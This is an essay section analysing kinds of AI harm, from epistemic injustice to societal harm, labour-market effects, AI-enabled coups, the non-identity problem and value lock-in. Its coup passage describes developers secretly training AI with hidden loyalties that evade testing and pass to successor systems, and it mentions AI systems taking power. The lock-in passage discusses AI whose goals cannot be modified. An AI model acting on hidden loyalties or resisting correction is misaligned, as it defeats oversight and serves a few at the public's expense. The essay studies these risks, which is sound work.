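Some people suffer epistemic harm because others fail to believe or understand them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging someone as a knower. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Her example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a Black defendant who is telling the truth. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the shared concepts they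 need to make sense of an experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who had been harassed struggled to explain what had happened to them, sometimes even to themselves.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI that produces text and images, and identifies four forms.

- Amplified testimonial injustice occurs when AI repeats and spreads a prejudiced account that was common in its training data.
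- In manipulative testimonial injustice, people deliberately use AI to discredit others, for example by fabricating evidence against a minority.
- Hermeneutical ignorance occurs when AI misrepresents people's experiences because it lacks the concepts to interpret them.
- Access injustice occurs when AI gives some groups worse information than others, perhaps because of the language they speak.

Fricker's account of testimonial injustice relies on a prejudiced listener, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot is prejudiced in the same sense as a juror. But the speaker loses credibility either way, and a developer who could have prevented this may be responsible. The English bias that Wright and colleagues measured could contribute to hermeneutical ignorance. If a model describes a country's history mainly as English-speaking writers see it, people there may find their own understanding of events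 missing from a source that everyone else consults.

This kind of harm is easy to miss in tests of accuracy. A chatbot could answer 99 per cent of medical questions correctly and still give less weight to symptoms that patients describe in a regional dialect. To detect this, an assessor would have to compare how the chatbot responds when different speakers give the same information.

### Is a contented believer harmed?

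Most of the examples so far involve some further loss, such as a missed cancer or a broken relationship. If epistemic harm matters only because of such losses, an assessor could in principle count them and ignore the beliefs. But if false belief is bad in itself, a comforting falsehood can harm someone even if it never causes any trouble.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, which you would believe were real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. If they are right, false beliefs about your life can make it go worse for you, however pleasant it feels.

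This intuition is less reliable than it seems. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could choose to return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half said they would stay. People who refuse to enter the machine may do so partly because they prefer the life they already have.

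Whether a false belief harms the person who holds it depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only pleasant and painful experiences matter, a false belief that causes no suffering does not harm the believer, and correcting it could do harm if the truth is painful. If people's lives go better when they get what they want, a false belief harms them when they want the truth. A woman who wants her husband to love her, and wrongly believes that he does, does not have what she wants. Some philosophers count knowledge as good for people whether or not they want it.

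Some false beliefs are probably not harmful in themselves. Someone who is wrong about the number of tiles on a station floor has lost nothing, and a patient's excessive optimism can even help her through a difficult treatment. It is much more plausible that a false belief is harmful in itself when it concerns something central to a person's life, such as whether their friends are real or whether their work has achieved anything.

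Contentment is also poor evidence that a person is unharmed when a false belief produced it. The users who gave good ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs were presumably satisfied at the time. A fair test is whether they would still be satisfied if they knew the truth and how they came to believe otherwise. Some would be. A grieving widow, for example, may knowingly prefer to talk to a chatbot that imitates her husband. But a man who left his family because a chatbot confirmed an imaginary conspiracy would probably fail the test, even if he now feels vindicated.

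Damaging people's ability to correct their beliefs is bad on nearly any of these views. Even people who care only about happiness need to find out what will make them happy, as people who care about knowledge, justice or God need to find out how to pursue those things. Someone who has chosen a comforting belief can still change their mind while they have the skills and sources to discover the truth. Without those, they are stuck with the belief even if it stops comforting them.

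## Societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes societal harm from individual and collective harm, and shows how one facial recognition system could cause all three. Suppose a police force uses a system that often confuses Black faces, and officers arrest an innocent man because of it. He suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm extends to people the system never scans, including white people, because they too have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

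Smuha, a legal scholar, thinks European law protects such shared interests poorly because it mostly relies on injured people to sue. They may never learn that an AI system was involved, or may be unable to prove that it caused the harm, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Those who know may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem). People can also consent to a practice that benefits them at others' expense (the egocentrism problem). For example, someone who lets an app study his personality in return for a free quiz may be helping a campaign to manipulate voters who did not consent.

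### Can a society suffer harm?

These problems explain why a harm might go unpunished, but they don't show that a society suffers anything its members do not. Reductionists deny that it can. They argue that only something that can fare well or badly can be harmed, and that a society can do neither because it has no experiences, and no desires apart from those of its members. They conclude that every harm to a society consists entirely of harms to people.

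Smuha's example does not refute this view, because individuals have an interest in living in an equal society. A reductionist can therefore accept that the system harms people it never scans, and add them to the list of those harmed. A case in which nobody can show a loss would be a better test of the view.

Suppose a campaign uses AI to trick 50,000 people who would have stayed at home into voting for its candidate, who wins by 40,000 votes. The deceptions together decided the election, although no single one did, since he would still have won with one vote fewer. Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. A reductionist can therefore treat the campaign as a single act and list everyone who is worse off under the wrong government.

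But suppose the winner governs exactly as his opponent would have. Nobody's taxes, health or safety are any different, so the list of harms to individuals looks empty. To add anything to it, a reductionist has to say that each citizen has an interest in choosing the government fairly, whatever the government then does. That is believable, but every citizen suffers this loss in the same way, including those who voted for the winner willingly, and an assessor would have to examine the election to discover it, because examining citizens one at a time would not reveal it.

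A reductionist can more easily account for a small bias in a widely used system. Imagine software that screens job applications and gives women an 18 per cent chance of an interview, when fair software would give them 20 per cent. Out of a million women, 20,000 miss an interview they should have had. None of them can prove it, because employers would have turned down 800,000 of the women anyway. The losses still fall on particular people and can be added together.

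Adding up harms can hide how they are distributed. If ten employers each reject 80 per cent of applicants, and decide independently, about 11 per cent of the people who apply to all ten get no interview. If all ten use the same software, and it rejects the same people each time, 80 per cent get no interview. The total number of rejections is the same, but they are concentrated on the same people. An assessor who tested one employer at a time would not detect the difference.

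The hardest case for reductionists is a court that people stop trusting. Smuha worries that officials with long backlogs will approve an AI system's suggestions without properly reviewing them. Imagine that judges do this, but every ruling is the same as it would have been otherwise, so no litigant loses anything. When the public finds out, a supplier who used to deliver goods on credit, because she could sue customers who didn't pay, starts demanding cash in advance. A tenant doesn't bother to challenge an illegal eviction. Both have lost something, but an assessor can't calculate each person's loss separately, because a court is useful to the supplier only if her customers expect everyone else to respect its rulings.

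Harm may always fall on people in the end, as reductionists hold, but an assessor can't necessarily find it by counting the people affected. For the election and the court, it works better to check whether the institution still does its job. Legislators can write "society as a whole" into a law, as the European Union did in its AI Act, without deciding whether a society has a welfare of its own. Similarly, the engineers who added the environment to their list of harms did so without deciding whether it can suffer.

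Smuha takes environmental law as a model because it lets people act without proving that they were injured. European authorities must assess a project's likely effects before they approve it, and the public can comment. An independent agency publishes data on the state of the environment. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and can challenge decisions made without following the rules. The comparison is weakest on measurement, since an oil spill is much easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law. Smuha proposes breaking the rule of law into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in an index that compares countries.

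### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Smuha follows Feinberg in defining harm as the *wrongful* setback of an interest, but societies can suffer great damage without much wrongdoing. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to the common division of AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They add structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives so that even competent, well-intentioned people make dangerous choices.

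Their historical example is the railway. On one prominent account of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking train timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves therefore had little time to find out what the others intended. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them.

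AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a country that feared losing its weapons might feel pressure to use them first in a crisis. A war that started this way might not involve any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe raise this possibility but don't claim to know how plausible it is.

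They suggest asking whether the risk would be much lower if one person had behaved differently. It would be if the danger came from a lone terrorist or a careless engineer. But if a slope is so steep that almost anything could start an avalanche, it is more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than to look for the skier who set off the avalanche.

Some apparent accidents also have structural causes. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

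The word "structural" can make it too easy to excuse people. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says the word suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Somebody at Uber clearly was, but it is possible to blame the engineers and still think that their replacements might well have done the same under the same pressure.

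The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for assigning blame. A company that gives up a dangerous shortcut may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that gives up a weapon may lose ground to one that keeps it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore think many structural risks need collective solutions, such as regulation and legal liability within a country and treaties between countries. They point to the Montreal Protocol, under which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

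Structural risk is also a reason to drop "wrongful" from the definition of societal harm. If a framework included only wrongful damage, an assessor could leave out a war that nobody wanted. It is simpler to define the harm by what people lose and treat blame separately.

### Rulers who no longer need people

AI could end rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers. Until now even dictators have needed these people, and their refusals have ended coups.

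| People a ruler needs | A time when they refused | What might replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | In August 1991, Soviet special forces did not storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed within three days | Autonomous weapons and military robots |
| Officials | In March 1920, German civil servants would not take orders from Wolfgang Kapp, whose troops had seized Berlin | AI systems that plan, administer and keep watch |
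| Workers | A general strike shut down Berlin, and Kapp gave up within a week | AI systems and robots that run transport, factories and power stations |

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen without this protection. It focuses mainly on future AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and describes three ways such AI could help a small group seize power.

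A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation but would remove someone who could have refused an illegal order. A developer could also secretly train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve the public. A well-hidden loyalty could go undetected in testing, and the system might pass it on to later systems that it helped to build. Finally, a few company executives or officials might have sole access to the most capable AI, giving them the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that would not leak their plans to the press.

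Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup needs conspirators, but the conditions for one could arise without anyone planning it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Whatever its leaders intended, a country that automated its army for that reason would lose the protection of soldiers who can refuse orders.

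Davidson and colleagues want developers to let outsiders check AI systems for secret loyalties, share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions, and build AI that refuses to help with coups. An AI system that refused illegal orders could provide some of the protection that soldiers have provided by refusing them. But somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse, and whoever controls its training could change that decision.

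A reader who commented on the report thinks such a coup would also make it much easier for AI systems to take power. The person behind the coup would have to trust the systems with the job and would have few people left to keep them under control.

These are forecasts, since no army can yet do without soldiers and nobody has carried out such a coup. There is better evidence that soldiers' refusal to shoot has protected people in the past, though it has often failed because many dictators found enough soldiers who were willing.

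If a ruler became this independent and then governed kindly, his subjects might be unharmed but at risk, as in relative disempowerment. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if he never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. By that standard, the subjects would already have lost something. Even without adopting Pettit's whole theory, a framework can recognize that people lose a means of protection when their ruler stops needing them, and an assessor can look for that loss before the ruler does anything cruel.

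### Jobs and income

A strike gives workers power only if employers need them, so employment figures matter for workers' power as well as their living standards. The newest figures show several declines that AI could be causing, but none proves that it is.

Call centres provide some of the clearest evidence that AI may be displacing workers. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put global call centre employment at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the workforce data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the eight most recent show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

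Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two moved together before ChatGPT's release. Since then, other office work has kept growing while call centres have stalled or shrunk. This comparison is more informative than the worldwide total because a general slowdown would probably have affected both. But it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as companies cutting back on customer service after the pandemic.

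Of the workers who leave call centres in these countries for other jobs, half go into customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent get jobs in technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher.

Other reports describe an industry that is still growing. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, writes that employment in overseas call centres continues to rise rapidly. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts the Philippine workforce at 2 million in 2025, nearly double its size in 2016. Some economists think AI makes customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. The reports contradict each other less than they seem to, because most of the period from 2016 to 2025 came before Revelio's peak, and worldwide employment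 can fall while work moves from rich countries to the Philippines.

In the United States, the change shows up mainly in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of between 4 and 5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from companies not hiring workers, rather than laying them off. They add that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

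The shortfall is another loss that no individual can prove they suffered, because a graduate who can't find work doesn't know whether she would have had one of the missing jobs. Its size also depends on how white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. The shortfall is 1.5 million jobs if growth would have continued as it did before the pandemic, and smaller if growth was going to slow anyway.

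Workers' share of American income is also at a record low. Pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The same measure was 58 per cent in 1980 and 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports a record low on a different official measure, which covers businesses outside farming.

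AI can't have caused most of this decline, because most of it happened too early. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the fall to 2001. Before that, the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent since the Second World War. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the drop since the pandemic followed a similar pattern to earlier ones. Richard Audoly, one of the economists who did the study, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling across all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall should be steepest in the industries that use it most.

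AI may still have contributed to the latest fall in American workers' share of income, or may do so soon. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent gains in American productivity predate AI. If Daco is right, AI has barely begun to affect workers' share of income.

A fall in workers' share of national income doesn't necessarily mean that they are getting poorer. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and workers' share drops from 58 to 50 per cent, their income rises from 58 to 100. In *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) questions the assumption that money has moved from workers to owners, and adds that some business owners' earnings from their own work may be wrongly recorded as income from capital. In *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026)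 objects that wages and salaries are only one component of national income. The figures from Axios support part of this objection. Between 1980 and 2025, workers' share fell by 6.6 percentage points and the share going to corporate profits rose by 4.5, so profits did not absorb the whole difference.

### When disruption counts as harm

Every major technology has put some people out of work, yet few people today would give up tractors or power looms. A framework that listed disruption as a harm two centuries ago would have classed as harmful most of the technologies that have since made people richer. AI might even reduce inequality. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) raises the possibility that AI will make workers more productive and help those on lower and middle incomes the most.

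This objection is persuasive about society's total gains, but some people can be harmed even when society gains overall. The handloom weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain were worse off than they would have been without power looms, and cheap cloth for later generations did not compensate them. But a baker who loses customers to a better bakery is also worse off, and few people think a regulator should prevent that. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that disappointed competitors have no right to be spared this kind of suffering unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

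These cases differ partly in whether the losers are compensated. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. That test may be useful for judging a policy, but a worker who loses a fifth of her pay is still worse off if nobody compensates her. Revelio's figures suggest that many former call centre workers don't find a job that makes up for the one they lost.

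People who would have held jobs that were never created are hard to compensate because nobody can identify them, but a general policy could still reach them. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers in a tight job market have more options and can demand better pay and conditions. Creating jobs would also preserve some of the power workers have because they are needed, which cash payments would not.

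An uncompensated loss becomes a societal harm when people lose something they relied on in common. Entry-level jobs may be an example. In American industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A law firm that hires fewer juniors saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced lawyers whom other firms have trained, but if every firm does the same, there will eventually be nobody to recruit. This is a structural risk because it arises without any firm misusing AI or any system malfunctioning. According to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio, the jobs most exposed to automation in poorer countries include a disproportionate number of the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a route into steady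 work.

The evidence for this loss is still weak, because a dip of a few per cent in job postings doesn't show that a profession has stopped training people. An assessor could track how many people gain experience in each profession, without having to prove that any particular graduate lost a career because of AI.

The severity of a societal harm depends heavily on whether people can reverse it. Call centre employment could recover from a 5.3 per cent fall, and a profession that had stopped training juniors could start training them again, although replacing the missing experts might take a decade. Shared knowledge can be harder to restore if the people who could rebuild it have gone. Concentrated power is the most dangerous case, because the people who lost power would also have lost the means to regain it. Workers whose pay has fallen can vote for a government that promises to compensate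 them, but only while a government that loses an election still has to leave office.

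## Harm to future generations

Intergenerational harm falls on future people, such as those who will live two hundred years from now. Unlike workers whose pay has fallen, they cannot vote, strike or sue over today's decisions. The harm is also hard to define, because some choices affect who those people will be, or whether there will be any.

| What a present choice does | Example | Is any later person worse off than they would otherwise have been? |
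|---|---|---|
| Passes a burden to people who will exist anyway | A walker leaves broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it a century later | Yes, the child |
| Changes which people will exist | A country uses up a resource, and the policy also changes who marries whom | No, if the later lives are worth living |
| Leaves nobody to exist | Humanity dies out | No, because there are no later people |

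Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, uses the example of a walker who leaves behind broken glass that later injures a child to show that people can harm someone who does not exist yet. He compares this to shooting an arrow into a distant wood and wounding a stranger. Distance in time does not excuse the walker, just as distance in space does not excuse the archer.

Almost any act changes who will exist, even if it only makes somebody miss a bus. Parfit thinks we can ignore such effects when we can't predict them. So if an engineer leaves a flaw in the software that runs a dam, and the flaw causes a flood that drowns someone sixty years later, the engineer has harmed that person in the ordinary sense. A framework can include delayed harms like this without a new theory.

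### Different policies, different people

A policy that reshapes a whole society is a harder case. Parfit points out that if your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, the child would have grown from different cells and would not have been you. Anything that changes when people meet, marry and have children therefore changes who exists. He asks how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Widespread use of AI will presumably have the same effect, since it changes where people work and how they spend their evenings.

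In his main example, a community chooses between conserving resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries, then much worse for many centuries than conservation would have. By the time things get worse, everyone alive owes their existence to the policy. Their lives are worth living, so they can hardly complain that it made them worse off.

The philosopher David Boonin breaks this kind of reasoning into five premises, which *The morality of creating lives not worth living* quotes. His own example is a woman deciding when to conceive. Applied to Depletion, the premises are:

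1. Choosing Depletion does not make the later people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Choosing Depletion does not harm anyone else.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not morally wrong.

It follows that choosing Depletion is not wrong, which few people can believe. This is the non-identity problem.

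Premise 2 is the comparative account of harm, and supporters of the non-comparative account reject it. They can say that if Depletion leaves people with a painful disease, it harms those people by putting them in a bad state, even though they would never have existed without it. But this reply works only if the later people are badly off. In one version of Parfit's example, they live much better than we do now, though much less well than other people would have lived under Conservation. The choice still looks like a serious mistake, even though it puts nobody in a bad state.

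Someone could instead reject premise 4 and say that Depletion violates later people's rights, whether or not it harms them. Parfit answers with the example of a man whose mother had him at 14. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, the man wrote an angry letter to *The Times* asking whether the politician thought he should never have been born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit says that such a man could waive any right his mother had violated, and that it would still have been better if she had waited and given a different child a better start. He grants that not everyone would waive their rights, so rights may provide some objection to Depletion, though none to the version in which later people live better than we do.

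He himself rejects premise 5. He proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. Philosophers call such a principle impersonal because it compares outcomes regardless of whether they are worse for any particular person.

Parfit tests the idea on two medical programmes, only one of which the government can afford. One would test pregnant women and treat a condition that gives their children a disability. The other would test women who hope to conceive and advise those with a different condition, which causes the same disability, to wait two months until it disappears. Either programme would result in 1,000 fewer children a year being born with the disability. The first would cure children who were going to exist anyway, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit judges the programmes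 equally worthwhile, and says he knows more people who agree than disagree.

Impersonal principles run into difficulty when the number of people also changes. Adding up everyone's welfare can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, much happier one. Ten billion people with a welfare of 90 each have a total of 900 billion, while a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that several proposed solutions lead to this result, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ranking populations by average welfare avoids this conclusion, but implies that a couple make the world worse by having a happy child who is slightly less happy than most people. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) was still working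 on a principle that gives extra weight to large benefits for individuals.

Boonin thinks all these replies fail, and accepts that the choice is not wrong. *Anonymity and non-identity cases* quotes him as still admitting that conceiving the better-off child "would produce significantly better consequences". An assessor whose job is to compare outcomes can use that admission without deciding whether anyone acted wrongly.

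Boonin (2019) also replies to the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who doubts that his approach can handle choices with three options. Many real choices have a third option. Suppose the community could deplete the resource but put some of the proceeds in a fund for whoever lives later. If setting up the fund would hardly change which people are born, then failing to set it up makes those people worse off in the ordinary way, and premise 1 can no longer be used to defend the decision. Similarly, developers who say that later generations will owe their existence to AI may still have had a safer way to introduce it that would have led to the same people being born.

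An impersonal principle is the best basis for a framework, because it is the only reply that gives grounds for objecting to Depletion even when later people are well off. The drawback is that some of the harm on the list then makes things worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

### When nobody comes later

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly and die young. Few think it would be wrong to decide against having a child who would be happy, or even that the child's happiness would be a reason to have it. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry. According to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Jan Narveson first formulated it in 1967. He later wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people".

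The asymmetry is intuitive but hard to justify, because if a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, a child's future happiness should be a reason to create it. Frick (2014), in *'Making people happy, not making happy people'*, argues that our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing. He compares this to promises. You should keep a promise you make, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them.

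In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan doubts the asymmetry because he thinks it relies on an ad hoc claim that the good and bad parts of a life have different kinds of value. He finds it more plausible that harming matters more than benefiting, which supports only the weaker view that we have some reason to create happy people but a stronger reason not to create miserable ones.

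These views have very different implications for extinction.

| View | What the absence of later people means |
|---|---|
| Full asymmetry | The happy lives that never happen are no loss, and avoiding the miserable ones is a gain |
| Weaker asymmetry | The missing happy lives are a loss, which the avoided misery partly or wholly offsets |
| Restricted neutrality | Other things being equal, it makes things neither better nor worse |

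Under the full asymmetry, a miserable life counts against a future, but happy lives do not count in its favor, even if there are a million of them for every miserable one. Taken alone, the view therefore seems to recommend extinction. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw uses similar reasoning to conclude that having children is wrong even if their lives would be worth living. In a later paper, McMahan responds that the asymmetry behind this argument is too strong, and that the weaker version generally permits people to have children. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a third position, restricted neutrality, on which what matters is doing our best for each person who does or ever will exist.

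None of these views implies that extinction harms people who are never born. Even if the missing lives are a great loss, as the weaker asymmetry allows, no one exists to suffer it. Extinction harms only those who die and anyone who lives through the last years. A framework should therefore not describe future generations as victims of extinction, but it can still count the loss of the future as part of what makes extinction bad, as Parfit did.

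### Making a regime last

The main way AI could harm people who do come later is through lock-in, in which a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs becomes nearly impossible to change. A mild form is common. Jedlička points out that societies often get stuck with a technology, even one that was never the best, because they have already paid for it and organised their work around it. They can usually switch if they are willing to spend enough.

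Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make a far more durable kind of lock-in possible. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that such lock-in would be feasible but say little about how likely it is.

If a government wants its constitution to last forever, later officials will interpret the words to suit themselves once the founders are no longer alive to consult. A government with AGI could store an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and start up a fresh copy whenever a question arose. Storing several digital copies and comparing them makes errors very rare. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a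 majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies on several continents protects the data from fires and earthquakes.

The government then needs staff who will carry out the constitution. Human officials have ambitions of their own, which AI systems might lack, but developers don't yet know how to guarantee an AI system's loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for such a regime, because human-level AI would be enough and the regime could ban rival systems. It could therefore use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race.

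Even loyal systems might change their values as they learned more. The government could regularly reset them to a tested state, have unchanged copies check their decisions, and have many copies vote on important questions. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' values, a cautious enough regime could prevent them from encountering it, or ban philosophy altogether.

Finally, the government has to survive its enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A government with unchallenged military power would have no foreign enemy able to defeat it. Its AI forces wouldn't mutiny, and it could assign an AI system to watch every citizen. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such a regime could last for at least millions of years, unless it met a hostile alien civilisation.

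The argument is weakest on drift and on dominance. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every way an AI system's values might change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that AI systems already help to develop their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantees. Steering AI reliably over many generations would presumably be even harder than steering it once. The regime would also have to prevent anyone from modifying its systems' goals, although many researchers think people need to be able to modify them to prevent accidents. The argument also requires the regime to dominate the whole world, which no government has ever done.

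Lock-in could be terrible without being permanent. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each century would last 100,000 years on average, which is twenty times as long as recorded history, though it would almost certainly not last a million years.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that leaders could begin with modest powers. If they were secure for ten years, they could use that time to make themselves secure for twenty more, and then for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He also expects a regime to choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps eventually of children, so that its subjects sincerely support it and it has little need for secret police.

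*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more ordinary reason for lock-in, which is that governments may want to make promises they can't break. For example, a country might deter an attack by arranging for AI systems to retaliate regardless of what its leaders decide at the time. Well-meaning people may also want to make some things permanent, such as basic rights or a ban on the worst weapons. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting.

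The non-identity problem may excuse the founding of a bad regime, but it doesn't excuse what the regime later does to its subjects. The founding changed who was born, so people who live under the regime 300 years later can't say that the founders made them worse off. But if the regime's AI systems imprison a dissident in year 300, she already exists, and she would be better off if they had left her alone. The systems harm her on the comparative account, and the founders built them to do it, much like a walker who leaves broken glass where a child will step. The excuse is better when the regime has designed its subjects to be content, since it then never needs to imprison anyone. But those people lack the ability to find out whether they are right to be content and to change things if they are not.

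### Lock-in without a regime

Beliefs could also become locked in without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from them again. People take the AI's answer as independent support for what they already thought, so they count the same evidence twice.

In their model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate some unknown quantity. Everyone keeps gathering evidence. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's stated belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

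(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is less than 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, the confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so the danger does not necessarily grow with the number of users.

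In one simulation, 100 copies of a small AI model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who secretly formed its views from theirs. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, because the "people" were AI models and received no new facts.

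The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. The results are mixed:

- Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Some of the other measures gave less clear results.
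- When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, they found a decline on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

The changes at the switching dates are the most interesting result, because most other influences on what people discuss would change gradually. But Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety dropped. Less varied messages also fall far short of beliefs that nobody can change. Fact-checking and AI that learns from something other than human opinion both counteract the loop.

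*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies a similar model to values. In this model, a population can settle on a consensus that suits most or all of its groups badly. Values that a developer builds into its AI pull minority cultures towards the centre even when people have little influence on one another. The danger is greater if institutions also adapt to what users believe, because those institutions then train the next generation of users and AI.

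### Discounting later harm

Someone who accepts that people in the future can suffer harm may still give that harm less weight than harm today. Economists do this with a discount rate, r, dividing a harm t years from now by (1 + r)ᵗ. The table shows how many deaths today would count the same as a million later deaths.

| Discount rate | In 50 years | In 200 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
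| 1% a year | 608,000 | 137,000 | 6,900 |
| 3% a year | 228,000 | 2,700 | Less than 1 |
| 5% a year | 87,000 | 58 | Far less than 1 |

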